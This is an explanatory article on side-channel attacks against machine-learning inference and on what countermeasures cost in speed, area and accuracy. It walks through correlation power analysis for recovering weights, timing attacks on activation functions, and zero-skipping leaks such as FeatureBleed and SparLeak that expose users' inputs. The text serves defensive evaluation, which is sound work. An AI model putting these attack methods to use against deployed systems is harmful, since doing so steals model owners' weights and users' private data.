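# What side-channel protection costs in machine-learning inference: speed, hardware and accuracy

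## How inference leaks, and how protection and its cost are measured

A side-channel attack recovers secret data from the physical behaviour of a computation instead of from a flaw in its program. The side channel is the unintended signal: the time the computation takes, the power the chip draws, the electromagnetic field around it, or the traces it leaves in memory shared with other programs. The idea comes from cryptography. In 1999 Paul Kocher, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun published differential power analysis, a way to extract cipher keys from a device by statistically analysing its power consumption. Makers of smart cards and other security chips have worked on countermeasures since.

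Side-channel attacks on neural networks came after those on encryption. Inference, or running a trained model on a new input, is a long sequence of simple arithmetic on numbers that the model's owner often wants to keep secret, and it leaks in much the same way as encryption. In 2019, Lejla Batina and colleagues recovered a network's layers, activation functions and weights from the electromagnetic emission of an ARM Cortex-M3, a cheap microcontroller. In *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* (2024), Jap, Breier and colleagues consider this the first comprehensive work in the area. Later attacks targeted graphics processors, reprogrammable chips and commercial accelerators.

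Countermeasures involve some mix of slower inference, extra hardware, higher energy use and lower accuracy. Anyone choosing among them has to consider how much harder each one makes the attack and how much slower or larger it makes the device, and both measurements are easy to misread.

### What a neuron computes, and why it leaks

A neural network consists of layers of neurons, and each neuron computes

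$$y = \sigma\left(\sum_i w_i x_i + b\right)$$

The inputs $x_i$ are data such as pixel values in the first layer, and the previous layer's outputs after that. Training fixes the weights $w_i$ and the bias $b$. The hardware multiplies one input by its weight, adds the product to a running total, and repeats this for every input. Then it adds the bias and applies the activation function $\sigma$. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With inputs 3 and 9, weights 5 and −2 and a bias of 1, the total is 15 − 18 + 1 = −2, and ReLU outputs 0. Each multiply-and-add step is called a multiply-accumulate operation, and a network for images performs millions of them per image.

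A chip's power consumption leaks information because the chip holds numbers as bits, and flipping a bit takes energy. *Power Side-Channel Attacks in Negative Capacitance Transistor (NCFET)* (2020) gives the usual explanation that the varying part of a chip's power depends largely on signals switching between 0 and 1, and that registers, which hold intermediate results, account for a significant portion of it. When a register stores the product of an input and a weight, the power at that instant depends on how many bits change, which depends on the product and therefore on the weight. Analysts model this simply with either the Hamming distance, which is the number of bits that flip between the old value and the new one, or the Hamming weight, which is the number of ones in the new value. The two are equal if the register previously held only zeros. Electromagnetic emission follows the same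 switching, and an attacker can measure it with a small probe near the chip, without cutting into the power line.

Running time can leak information about the data wherever the program's path depends on that data. A programmer may write ReLU as an "if" statement, whose two outcomes may take different amounts of time. *Double Strike* (Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues, 2026) used an ARM Cortex-M4 microcontroller on which one outcome of a branch takes one clock cycle and the other at least two, which was enough to visibly change the length and shape of the power signal. Hardware that skips multiplications by zero to save time has the same problem on a larger scale, since inputs that produce more zeros finish sooner. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) describes an attack that used such timing differences to predict which class a network had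 assigned to its input.

Some attacks need no statistics. A trace is a recording of a side-channel signal during one run of the computation. In a single trace, convolution layers (which slide a small filter across an image) often appear as a long repeating pattern and ReLU as sharp spikes. Softmax, the function that turns final scores into probabilities, appears as a smooth curve. An attacker who can see these patterns can identify the types of layers and their rough order. The survey calls this simple power analysis and notes that counting layers is harder on parallel hardware, where many operations overlap in the signal.

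### Correlation power analysis

Recovering the weights is harder, because one multiplication contributes little to the power signal and the noise is large. The standard method is correlation power analysis, in which the attacker makes several guesses at a secret value, predicts the power draw for each, and keeps the guess whose predictions best match many measured traces.

Suppose the secret is a single weight and the attacker can choose the inputs. The attacker feeds in 1, 3, 9 and 13 and measures the power drawn during each multiplication. If the weight is 5, the products are 5, 15, 45 and 65, which in binary contain two, four, four and two ones. If it is 6, the products are 6, 18, 54 and 78, which contain two, two, four and four ones. The measurements below are invented.

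| Input | Measured power (arbitrary units) | Ones in the product if the weight is 5 | Ones in the product if the weight is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3.9 | 4 | 2 |
| 9 | 4.2 | 4 | 4 |
| 13 | 1.8 | 2 | 4 |

The measured column rises and falls with the predictions for 5 (a correlation of 0.98) and has almost nothing to do with those for 6 (−0.05). A real attack does the same with every possible weight and far more traces. Jap and colleagues set it out for networks that store each weight in 8 bits, which leaves 256 candidates from −128 to 127. For candidate $k$ and input $j$, let $h_{k,j}$ be the predicted Hamming weight of the product and $l_j$ the measured signal. The score of the candidate is Pearson's correlation coefficient over all $M$ inputs,

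$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{M} (h_{k,j}-\bar h_k)(l_j-\bar l)}{\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{M} (h_{k,j}-\bar h_k)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{M} (l_j-\bar l)^2}}$$

and the attacker picks the candidate with the largest absolute score. Then comes the next weight. Once the attacker has a whole layer, they can compute that layer's outputs for any input. Those outputs are the inputs to the next layer, so the attack proceeds inward. The weak point is that mistakes travel with it. A wrong weight early on spoils the predictions for everything behind it.

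Some weights also can't be told apart this way. In the small example, a weight of 10 would have predicted exactly the same column as a weight of 5, because doubling a positive number moves its bits one place to the left and leaves the count of ones unchanged. *SystemC Model of Power Side-Channel Attacks Against AI Accelerators* (2023) reports a similar ambiguity with the Hamming-distance model, where several candidates that were shifted copies of one another scored about the same. The attack still narrowed the search drastically.

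Jap and colleagues applied the method to GoogleNet, an image classifier with about 6.8 million parameters, and the reconstructed model's accuracy was within one percentage point of the original's. They simulated a well-behaved leakage signal, however, so the result doesn't show how accurate a model reconstructed from measurements on a real board would be. The survey by Mohammadi and colleagues cites an attack on real hardware, BarraCUDA, which recovered weights from the electromagnetic emission of a Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia graphics processor for embedded use. The attack needed about 15 million traces, recorded over ten days.

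Using a statistic other than correlation would not help an attacker much. Mangard, Oswald and Standaert (2011) showed in *One for all* that the popular choices (differences of means, correlation, Bayesian methods) are essentially equivalent when they use the same leakage model and are applied to a single point in time. A defence therefore has to change the signal or the attacker's ability to predict it.

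### A device in the attacker's hands, or a server shared with the attacker

Which signals matter depends on the attacker's access. In one setting, the attacker holds the device, such as a camera, drone, medical sensor or phone. They can open the case, place a probe, feed in inputs of their choice and record for as long as they like. The main worries are power consumption and electromagnetic emission. Papers differ in how much they assume the attacker knows, and a defence that works against a less informed attacker may fail against a better informed one. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *No TPU Left Behind*, assume an attacker who knows the shape of the network but not the chip's internal design or its compiler. Casalino and colleagues assume one who knows the implementation down to its individual instructions and lacks only the parameters and the training data.

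In the other setting, the attacker rents space on the same server as the victim and never touches the machine. They can observe timing, especially that of shared hardware such as the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. If a piece of data loads unusually fast, the attacker learns that someone else has just used it. In Cache Telepathy, an attack that Mohammadi and colleagues describe, the attackers used this method to see which matrix-multiplication routines a network called and how often, and from that they worked out the sizes of the layers. For VGG-16, a well-known image classifier, this reduced the number of possible architectures from 5.4 trillion to 16. Language-model servers also have caches of their own that leak users' prompts, but that is a separate problem with separate defences.

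Running inference in a data centre does not rule out power analysis, because some processors report their own power consumption to software. Jap and colleagues cite DeepTheft, an attack that used such a meter to recover network architectures without a probe. Measurements made this way are much coarser than those from a probe.

Side channels can leak a model's weights, its architecture or its users' inputs. The owner paid to train the weights, and anyone who obtains them can copy the model or study it to find inputs that fool it. The architecture (the number, type and size of the layers) is worth less alone, but an attacker needs it before trying to recover the weights. The inputs belong to the user and may be medical scans or private messages. They can leak even when the model does not. Mohammadi and colleagues report an experiment in which a classifier trained on electromagnetic traces identified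 the handwritten digit a network was processing about 88% of the time, with no knowledge of the network. Protecting one of these may do nothing for another, and Kurian and colleagues state that their defence covers weights but not inputs.

### Three families of defence

The running time of constant-time code does not depend on the data it processes. The programmer replaces every data-dependent branch with arithmetic that does the same work whatever the data, and avoids instructions whose duration varies with their operands. This closes the timing channel but does not reduce leakage through power use or electromagnetic emissions, because even when a multiplication always takes one cycle, the number of bits it flips still depends on the weight.

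Masking splits each secret value into random pieces, called shares, so that no single share reveals anything about the value. The device computes on the shares and recombines them only at the end. Two shares can provide first-order security, meaning resistance to attacks that use the average signal at one point in time. Masking is the only one of the three backed by a mathematical argument that it resists power analysis. It adds work because the device must process every share and keep generating fresh random numbers.

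Hiding leaves the secret values unchanged but makes their signal weaker, noisier or harder to locate in time. A designer can add a noise generator, build logic that switches the same number of bits whatever the data, or shuffle independent operations into a random order on each run. Hiding tends to add less overhead than masking and to be easier to add to an existing design, but the signal is still there and enough traces will reveal it. A designer can calculate how many traces that takes.

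### Measuring resistance by the number of traces

The most direct measure of resistance is the number of traces an attacker needs to recover the secret. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025), another survey, calls this measurement to disclosure. This number depends mainly on the correlation $\rho$ between the predictions for the correct guess and the measured signal.

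The reasoning is short. A correlation that someone computes from $n$ traces scatters around its true value by about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The right guess has a true correlation of $\rho$ and a typical wrong guess has one of zero. Both scatter, so the gap between them has a standard error of about $\sqrt{2/n}$. To be confident that the right guess stands out, the attacker wants the gap to be 3.72 standard errors wide, which leaves about one chance in ten thousand of ranking a given wrong guess above the right one. Setting $\rho = 3.72\sqrt{2/n}$ and solving for $n$ gives

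$$n \approx \frac{28}{\rho^2}$$

*Power Analysis Attacks*, the field's standard textbook by Mangard, Oswald and Popp, gives the rule of thumb that, for small correlations, the number of traces an attacker needs is inversely proportional to the square of the correlation. At a correlation of 0.1 the attacker needs about 2,800 traces, and at 0.01 about 280,000. Reductions in signal that look modest can therefore be worth having.

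How long it takes to collect 280,000 traces depends on how fast the device runs. BarraCUDA collected its 15 million traces at an average of about 17 per second. At that rate, 2,800 traces take under three minutes and 280,000 take four and a half hours. A correlation of 0.001 would require 28 million traces, or nearly three weeks. All of these are feasible for an attacker who owns the device, but they may well not be if the device limits how often it answers, or if it belongs to someone else who would notice.

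The rule can also be used in reverse, to estimate the correlation from a published trace count. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025) reports that an attack recovered the weights of an unprotected implementation after a few hundred traces, but failed against the shuffled version even with 50,000, the most that the experiment used. A few hundred traces correspond to a correlation of around 0.3, while surviving 50,000 means only that the correlation had dropped below about 0.024. If it was 0.02, the attack would have succeeded with 70,000 traces. The 50,000 figure is therefore a lower bound on the number of traces needed, set by how many the testers used.

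### The leakage test

Running a full attack on every weight of every design is slow, and the outcome depends on the skill of whoever runs it. So most papers report a leakage test as well, or instead. The usual one is Test Vector Leakage Assessment, or TVLA. The testers record one set of traces while the device processes the same fixed input again and again, and another while it processes random inputs, normally mixing the two during recording. At each point in time they compute Welch's t-statistic,

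$$t = \frac{m_{\text{fixed}} - m_{\text{random}}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{v_{\text{fixed}}}{n_{\text{fixed}}} + \dfrac{v_{\text{random}}}{n_{\text{random}}}}}$$

where $m$, $v$ and $n$ are the mean, the variance and the number of traces in each set. If the signal does not depend on the data, the two means should agree up to noise. By convention an absolute score above 4.5 counts as detectable leakage. Without any leakage a single point in time crosses that line about seven times in a million, so in a recording with a million points a few will cross it by luck, and careful testers repeat the measurement to see whether the same points come up again.

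Now take $N$ traces in total, split evenly, with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in both sets. The formula becomes

$$t = \frac{m_{\text{fixed}} - m_{\text{random}}}{2\sigma}\,\sqrt{N}$$

The fraction depends on the device and the measuring set-up, while the square root depends only on how many traces the tester collects. Suppose that the two means differ by 2% of the noise, so that the expected score is $0.01\sqrt{N}$. With 10,000 traces the score is 1 and the device passes comfortably. With 202,500 it reaches 4.5, and with a million it is 10 and the same device clearly fails. *Power Side Channels in Security ICs* (2016) likewise notes that, in power analysis generally, even a very small difference becomes statistically significant with enough traces.

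This makes reported scores more useful, because one can convert them into the number of traces needed to detect a leak. Kurian and colleagues tested their defence on Google's Edge TPU, a small commercial accelerator, running a two-layer network that recognises handwritten digits. With 100,000 traces, the peak score in the second layer fell from 312 to 101, which they report as a reduction of 67.6%. The unprotected layer would cross 4.5 after roughly 20 traces and the protected one after roughly 200, though the scaling is only approximate at such small numbers. Needing about ten times as many traces to detect the leak is a real gain, but the protected layer still fails the test by a wide margin.

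In a stronger configuration from the same paper, measured with 20,000 traces, most points of the second layer score below 4.5 and the peak is slightly above. With 100,000 traces, every score that reflects real leakage would grow by a factor of about 2.2. A point that scored 4.4 would be expected to reach nearly 10, and only points below about 2 would stay under 4.5. The reduction in leakage is large either way, but the threshold is meaningful only for a stated number of traces.

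Passing the test with more traces would still not prove that a device doesn't leak. The basic test compares averages, which can be equal even when the spread of the signal, or the way two points in time in a trace vary together, depends on the secret. A masked design with two shares leaks in this way. Schneider's (2022) doctoral thesis extended the theory of the t-test to such higher-order leakage, and the 2025 survey on power attacks describes a third-order attack on a first-order masked implementation of PRESENT-80, a small cipher. The test also covers only the inputs, probe position and signal processing that the testers chose.

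An estimate of protection may not hold against a different attack. MACPruning is a defence that randomly skips the less important pixels of an image, and its designers calculated that the number of traces an attacker needs would grow exponentially. Casalino and colleagues noticed that skipped, unskipped and important pixels each left a recognisable pattern in the trace. They sorted the patterns, discarded those they did not need, and ran an ordinary correlation attack on the rest. The original calculation had assumed an attacker who does not sort. They recovered 96% of the important weights among the first eight of each neuron. The original code was not public, so they attacked their own version of the defence, but they also argue that a version without the branches that reveal the patterns would fall to a modified attack. Kocher (2005) notes in *Design and Validation Strategies for Obtaining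 Assurance in Countermeasures to Power Analysis* that a tester can demonstrate insecurity conclusively, while evidence of security stays open-ended.

A network can fail the test without revealing its weights. The fixed and random sets contain different inputs, and the first layer processes the input directly, so its signal will differ between the sets however well the weights are hidden. In the digit network, the first layer's score fell only from 155 to 152, which Kurian and colleagues attribute to the input. A high score there is bad for the user's privacy, but only running the attack can show how hard the weights are to extract.

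### Measuring the cost

Latency is the time from an input's arrival to the model's output. It matters when a person or a system, such as a car's brakes, needs the output promptly. Throughput is the number of inferences completed per second, and it determines how many users a server can support. Either can change without the other.

Area is the amount of circuitry a design uses. On a custom chip, designers measure it in square millimetres or logic gates. On an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure, they count lookup tables (small blocks that compute logic functions) and flip-flops (one-bit stores). Energy per inference is power multiplied by time, so a design that draws one and a half times the power for twice as long uses three times the energy. In a battery-powered sensor, the extra energy use becomes a problem sooner than the added latency. Memory is the space needed for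 the extra code, weights and intermediate results.

Masking and shuffling also use random bits on every run. The generator that makes them takes area, time and energy, so an area figure that leaves it out is too low. Accuracy falls when a defence changes what the network computes by rounding, skipping work or retraining, but masking with exact arithmetic should not affect it.

A defence's effect on memory, accuracy or speed rarely indicates its effect on the other two. When Kurian and colleagues protected two layers of EfficientNet-EdgeTPU-S, a larger image classifier, the stored model grew by 4% and accuracy fell from 87.4% to 87.1%, but inference time more than tripled, from 19.5 to 62 milliseconds. That defence adds little burden where memory is the main constraint, but it is too slow for video at 30 frames a second, which leaves 33 milliseconds per frame.

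The overhead of protection is most often overlooked when it takes the form of extra circuit area instead of extra time. In an invented example, a chip has room for 100 units of circuit, and an inference engine occupies 10 units and finishes one input in a millisecond. Ten copies fit, and together they complete 10,000 inferences per second. A designer then adds protection that keeps the latency at one millisecond but uses five times the circuit. The designer can truthfully report no slowdown, even though only two copies now fit and the chip's throughput falls to 2,000 inferences per second.

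| Design | Area (units) | Latency | Copies that fit | Inferences per second | Area × latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 10 | 1 ms | 10 | 10,000 | 10 |
| Protected, larger circuit | 50 | 1 ms | 2 | 2,000 | 50 |
| Protected, slower circuit | 10 | 5 ms | 10 | 2,000 | 50 |

The last column is the area-delay product, which is circuit area multiplied by running time. Using more hardware does not by itself improve it. The two protected designs have the same product, so filling a chip with copies of either one gives four fifths less throughput than filling it with the unprotected design. But a camera that processes one frame at a time has no use for ten copies, so the larger, faster circuit suits it better if the bigger chip is affordable.

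The product of area and latency does not suit the many accelerators that are pipelined, meaning that they start on a new input before finishing the last. For those, the relevant delay is the interval between successive results. The product also leaves out energy and memory traffic. A software defence on an existing chip adds no area, so its overhead is in time, memory or accuracy.

### What a fair comparison holds constant

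Published overheads are ratios, so their meaning depends on the baseline. Jap and colleagues cite a masked design for binarized networks (networks whose weights and activations take only two values) that uses 34.2% fewer flip-flops and 42.6% fewer lookup tables than earlier protected designs, at similar latency. These figures show progress within masking, but not how much overhead masking adds to an unprotected network. Comparing with an unprotected baseline that nobody has optimised is also misleading, because it makes the protected version look only a little slower. The baseline should be the unprotected design that the buyer would otherwise have used, on the same chip and at the same clock speed.

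Overheads must also be compared at the same numerical precision, because precision affects both how hard a network is to protect and how hard it is to attack. In a binarized network, a multiplication is a single logic gate, which takes little extra hardware to protect, while an 8-bit multiplication needs a sizeable circuit. An 8-bit weight has 256 possible values and a 32-bit weight has more than four billion, so attackers on high-precision networks usually settle for approximate values. An overhead measured on a binarized network for handwritten digits will not carry over to an 8-bit image classifier or anything larger.

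Overhead also depends on how much of the network the defence covers. Jap and colleagues mention random delays in the activation functions that add a low overhead of between 2.8% and 11%. The figure is for one fully connected layer of 4,096 neurons, and the delays conceal only the timing of the activation. Protecting a few layers can be sensible when known attacks start there. Papers should still state the coverage next to the overhead, since the same percentage adds ten times as much when it applies to all of the work as when it applies to a tenth of it.

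The last item is the number of traces. The smallest leak a test can detect shrinks with the square root of that number, so under equal noise, passing the leakage test with a million traces rules out leaks about seven times smaller than passing with 20,000. But a better probe or a quieter board can improve detection more than a tenfold increase in traces. The comparison is therefore safest when one team has measured both designs on the same bench and the unprotected version visibly fails in the same set-up. If the unprotected version also passes, the measurement was too weak to test the defence.

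## Making running time independent of the data

Timing is easy for an attacker to measure. A remote user of a prediction service can time the replies with an ordinary clock, and someone who holds the device can time each step of the computation. Step-by-step timings can reveal a model's weights without correlation power analysis. Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan (2021) showed this in *Leaky Nets* on three small processors where ReLU took a different number of clock cycles for positive and negative totals.

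Maji and colleagues set every input of a neuron except one to zero, raised the remaining input from 0 to 255, and noted where the duration of ReLU changed. In one example, the bias is 108 and the weight is −3, so the total is 108 − 3x and crosses zero at x = 36. A single crossing gives only the ratio of bias to weight, but the crossings for several weights of the same neuron together determine the bias, and then the weights. On a two-layer network for handwritten digits, the attack recovered whole-number weights exactly and floating-point weights to within 1%. It requires physical access, because Maji and colleagues needed the power trace to see where each ReLU began and ended. A remote attacker usually gets only the total time.

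### Where the time varies

Branches, such as the one in a simple ReLU, are the most obvious reason running time depends on the data. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, often contains a branch too. *Privado* (2018) describes both as an "assign-or-nothing" pattern, in which the program writes a value only when a condition holds.

Mathematical library routines can also make running time depend on the data. The activation functions sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, and tanh, which has a similar S shape but runs from −1 to 1, both need exponentials, and library code takes different times to compute these for different inputs. Breier, Jap and colleagues (2023), in *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks*, timed the functions on an ARM Cortex-M4 microcontroller running at 7 MHz. Sigmoid took between 0.39 and 0.48 milliseconds,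 tanh between 0.44 and 0.60, and ReLU about 0.02. An attacker who measures the time can therefore learn which function the network uses and something about the input.

Even multiplication can take more or less time depending on the data. Cheap processors without floating-point hardware multiply floating-point numbers in software, and Maji and colleagues found that on the 8-bit ATmega328P the duration depended on the digits of both numbers. Some accelerators also skip multiplications by zero, which is a harder problem because they are designed to save time this way.

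### Random delays

In 2023, Breier and colleagues added a random delay to each evaluation of the activation function. They drew the delay from a normal distribution whose spread was much larger than the timing differences they wanted to hide. With the delay, the timings of the three activation functions looked alike on a plot and passed the leakage test with 5,000 runs on a fixed input and 5,000 on random inputs.

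The reported overhead of 2.8% to 11% is for one neuron with 4,096 inputs. On the test board, a multiplication took 11.65 microseconds and an addition 11.24, so the neuron's arithmetic took about 94 milliseconds. The measured activation times rose to between 6 and 7 milliseconds on average, which adds about 7%. The paper gives the mean delay as 0.6 milliseconds, which doesn't fit its measurements. The percentage looks small partly because the arithmetic was slow. Compiler optimisation was switched off, and each multiply-and-add took about 160 clock cycles. If the arithmetic ran ten times faster, the same delays would add about two thirds to the neuron's arithmetic time.

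The more serious problem is that a delay with the same distribution for every function raises all the average running times by the same amount, so an attacker can still recover the differences between them by averaging. Tyvodar, Rechberger and colleagues (2026) tested this on a Cortex-M4 at 84 MHz in *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers*. They used their own version of the method, not the original code, although all four designers of the 2023 defence were on the team.

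| Function | Average without delays (µs) | Average with delays (µs) | Added (µs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.14 | 9.96 | 9.82 |
| Sigmoid | 2.63 | 12.38 | 9.75 |
| Tanh | 4.80 | 14.52 | 9.72 |

Their attack begins with 10,000 timings of each function on a device that the attacker controls. From these the attacker computes a mean $m_c$ and a variance $v_c$ for each function $c$. Then they collect timings $t_1, \dots, t_n$ from the target and, in effect, give each candidate the penalty

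$$D_c = n \ln v_c + \frac{1}{v_c}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(t_i-m_c)^2$$

Timings that lie far from a candidate's mean add the most to its penalty, so the right function ends up with the lowest penalty. In all three cases, its penalty was clearly lower than the others after about 2,000 measurements. Fewer would probably be enough. The standard deviation was about 4.5 microseconds and the smallest gap between two averages was 2.1 microseconds, so about 250 measurements should bring the error rate for that pair down to one in ten thousand. A layer of 4,096 neurons evaluates its activation function 4,096 times per inference, so an attacker who can time each evaluation, and whose reference inputs resemble the real ones, may need only one inference.

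The original delays were much wider in proportion to the gaps and would have taken longer to defeat. If their spread was about 3.2 milliseconds, as stated, telling sigmoid from tanh would need roughly 120,000 measurements, or about 30 inferences through such a layer. Passing the leakage test had not ruled out this attack, because the test compared different inputs to the same function, while the attack compares different functions.

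Here the attacker learns which of three functions a layer uses, but none of its weights. The gain is modest, though the defence was meant to hide which function the layer uses.

### Constant-time activation functions

Tyvodar and colleagues then removed the variation itself, on the same board. The first of their method's four parts is selection without branches. Maji and colleagues had published a compact version for an 8-bit ReLU. The processor copies the sign bit into all eight positions, inverts the result to get a mask, and takes the bitwise AND of the mask and the original number.

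| Step | Input −123 | Input 123 |
|---|---|---|
| Number in binary | 10000101 | 01111011 |
| Mask | 00000000 | 11111111 |
| Number AND mask | 00000000 | 01111011 |

The instructions are the same in both columns. To choose between two arbitrary results, the program computes both, applies the mask to one and the inverted mask to the other, and merges them.

The second part replaces the library exponential with a ratio of two polynomials, known as a Padé approximation:

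$$\tanh(x) \approx x\,\frac{135135 + 17325x^2 + 378x^4 + x^6}{135135 + 62370x^2 + 3150x^4 + 28x^6}$$

This approximation of tanh uses the same sequence of multiplications, additions and one division for every input. At x = 1 it gives 0.761594, correct to six decimal places. Sigmoid takes little extra computation, since it equals $\tfrac12(1+\tanh(x/2))$.

For large inputs the ratio grows like x/28, while the true tanh levels off at 1. The third part, saturation, therefore replaces the result with 1 or −1 when |x| exceeds about 4.97. At that threshold, the ratio and the constant have the same error, just under 0.0001. The program always computes the ratio and uses a mask to choose between it and the constant, so crossing the threshold doesn't change the running time.

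The last part is cycle alignment, which makes every function take equally long. ReLU needs far less computation than tanh, so Tyvodar and colleagues padded it with dummy arithmetic and a few empty instructions. They also built a larger set of functions that includes GELU and Swish, two smooth functions similar to ReLU.

| Function | Cycles in the three-function version, before → after | Cycles in the five-function version, before → after | Largest error found |
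|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 12 → 88 | 9 → 108 | none |
| Sigmoid | 221 → 88 | 161 → 108 | 0.00005 |
| Tanh | 403 → 88 | 157 → 108 | 0.0001 |
| GELU | – | 103 → 108 | 0.0004 |
| Swish | – | 174 → 108 | 0.0011 |

Every tested input took the same number of cycles. The errors are small compared with the rounding in an 8-bit network, where neighbouring values between 0 and 1 are about 0.004 apart. The error figure for Swish is somewhat too low, because the test used only whole numbers and the function switches to its saturated form at 8. Just above 8, the error is about 0.0027. Nobody has yet measured how these errors affect the accuracy of a complete network.

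In these measurements, sigmoid and tanh run faster with protection, while ReLU runs much slower. The speedups come from the polynomial approximation, which an unprotected program could also use. A fair baseline would be the same polynomials with ordinary branches, but Tyvodar and colleagues don't report one. Their library baseline also changes between experiments, with tanh averaging 403 cycles in the first and taking about 225 in even the slowest run of the second. The wider range of inputs can't easily explain the difference, so the code or the build probably differed. Constant-time tanh takes 78% less time than the first baseline but 31% less than the second.

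The compiler had already turned the plain, 12-cycle version of ReLU into branch-free code whose running time didn't depend on the input. The protected version takes another 76 cycles only to make ReLU indistinguishable from the slower functions, so the plain version is enough if the choice of activation function isn't secret.

### The effect on a whole layer

Multiplications usually take up most of a layer's running time, so even a much slower activation function may add little to the total. The estimates below are for a ReLU neuron and assume five cycles per multiply-accumulate, a round number that was not measured. Constant-time ReLU adds 76 cycles, and the random delays in the re-test added about 820.

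| Inputs per neuron | Cycles for multiply-accumulates | Added by constant-time ReLU | Added by random delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (one 3 × 3 filter) | 45 | 133% | 1,440% |
| 144 (3 × 3 filter over 16 channels) | 720 | 10% | 112% |
| 4,096 | 20,480 | 0.4% | 4% |

Random delays have about eleven times the overhead of constant-time code, and they failed as a protection. There seems to be little reason to use them for activation functions on a microcontroller. The table also shows why the overhead for a 4,096-input layer is a poor guide to the overhead for a small convolutional network, where each activation follows far fewer multiplications.

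The multiplications must also take the same time whatever the data. For processors without floating-point hardware, Maji and colleagues stored all of a layer's weights on a common scale, which turns floating-point arithmetic into whole-number arithmetic. On the ATmega328P, the time for 25 multiply-accumulates rose 25%, from 6,828 cycles to 8,541. On a Cortex-M0+ and a RISC-V chip, which multiply 32-bit numbers in hardware, it fell from 8,406 cycles to 2,258 and from 7,530 to 209, respectively. The stored weights also shrank by a quarter. As with tanh, most of the gain comes from replacing slow software, and a designer who already uses whole-number weights would not see it.

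Constant-time code can still leak information through total running time and power use. *Stealing Neural Networks via Timing Side Channels* (2018) found that total time grows linearly with depth, so an attacker can still estimate the number of layers. Branchless selection may even produce a strong power signal, since the mask is all zeros for negative inputs and all ones for positive inputs. When Maji and colleagues compared the power traces of their constant-time ReLU for the two signs, the t-score passed 4.5 after about 25 measurements. Correlation power analysis also recovered the sign and size of a weight from their constant-time multiplication.

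### Compilers can put the branches back

Constant-time source code does not guarantee a constant-time program, because the compiler may insert a branch where it expects one to run faster than a mask. Tyvodar and colleagues found that an ordinary conditional expression gave regular timing for ReLU, but the same style of code did not for saturation, so they wrote the masks out explicitly. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) reports a similar case in TensorFlow's library for microcontrollers, whose ReLU contained a data-dependent branch when compiled without optimisation but none when compiled for small size.

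Explicit masks help, but a compiler can turn them into branches. LLVM, the framework behind the Clang compiler, has a simplification step that replaces mask arithmetic with a general "select" operation, which a later step may turn into a branch. Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Bad*, examined 5,716 compiled versions of eight cryptographic libraries. After filtering out problems already present in the source code, they found secret-dependent branches in 7.5% of the versions and secret-dependent memory accesses in 6.4%. Specialists wrote those libraries with timing attacks in mind. Machine-learning libraries are written without that care, so they are unlikely to do better.

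Preventing this slows programs only slightly. In *Fun with flags*, Geimer and Maurice (2025) switched off a handful of optimisations in the LLVM and GCC compilers. This removed every leak the compilers had added to constant-time code in their tests, with an average slowdown of between 0.4% and 3.3%. However, they tested cryptographic code on a laptop processor, and one of the optimisations they disabled in LLVM was vectorisation, which processes several numbers at once. Neural networks rely heavily on vectorisation, so they could slow down more. Disabling it only for the functions that need protection would reduce that risk.

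More durable solutions tell the compiler which code must keep a running time independent of the data. In *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits described a built-in selection operation that LLVM's optimiser must leave unchanged. The patch was still in code review in May 2026. *FreeSBee* (2026) modifies CompCert, a compiler with a mathematical proof of correctness. The programmer marks the secrets, and the compiler removes the branches that depend on them and keeps such branches out of the final program. On larger processors, how long an instruction takes can also depend on its operands, and *Zebrafix* (2025) mentions modes on ARM and Intel chips that prevent this. With any of these methods, developers need to inspect the machine code and time the finished program, and repeat both checks after every compiler update.

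### Skipped zeros

ReLU often turns a large share of the values inside a network into zeros, and multiplying by them adds nothing to the result. *Bit-Tactical* (2018) gives a small example with 16 products and four multipliers. An ordinary design takes four cycles whatever the values are. If only six of the products have no zero factor, ideal skipping would take two cycles. In *SCNN*, Parashar, Rhu and colleagues (2017) found that their zero-skipping accelerator ran real networks 2.7 times as fast as a comparable ordinary one and was 2.3 times as energy-efficient.

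But the number of zeros, and therefore the running time, depends on the input. In *FeatureBleed*, Asher, Dizani and colleagues (2026) exploited this using only the response time of a prediction service. In their scenario, a client sends a patient's identifier, and the service looks up a private record and feeds it to the model. The client sees only the final label. On hospital data, a classifier trained on these response times identified the correct surgical procedure from ten options 61% of the time when the model ran on Intel's AMX matrix unit and 70% of the time on an Nvidia A100. Intel and Nvidia confirmed the findings and recommended software defences.

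The obvious remedy is to stop skipping unnecessary multiplications. Asher and colleagues estimate that this would double inference time on AMX and raise the energy per operation by up to 25%. A design like SCNN would lose its full 2.7-fold speedup. Clever coding can't avoid this loss, because the time saved by skipping multiplications reveals how many were skipped.

Padding adds much less time in their measurements. The service holds back every reply until the worst-case time has passed, which added 7.24% on average on the hospital data. The difference from 100% is large because between 80% and 90% of the values were zeros. The service could skip most multiplications even for the slowest request, so the worst case was close to the average. Inputs that vary more would need more padding, and a reply sent after the limit reveals that its request took longer. Padding also protects only against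 an attacker who observes the replies, because one with a probe on the chip can still see when the computation stops.

Language models have a related optimisation called sparse attention. For each new piece of text, the model reads only the parts of the preceding text that look relevant, perhaps a tenth of it, so the parts it reads depend on the conversation. *SparLeak* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) used a spy program on the same graphics processor to infer these choices from disturbances in shared memory hardware. The attack identified private attributes of users' queries with 90.9% success and reconstructed responses with 87.3% success. Padding the reply time would not help, because the spy observes which memory the model reads. Adding random choices to the selection weakened the attack but worsened the model's output.

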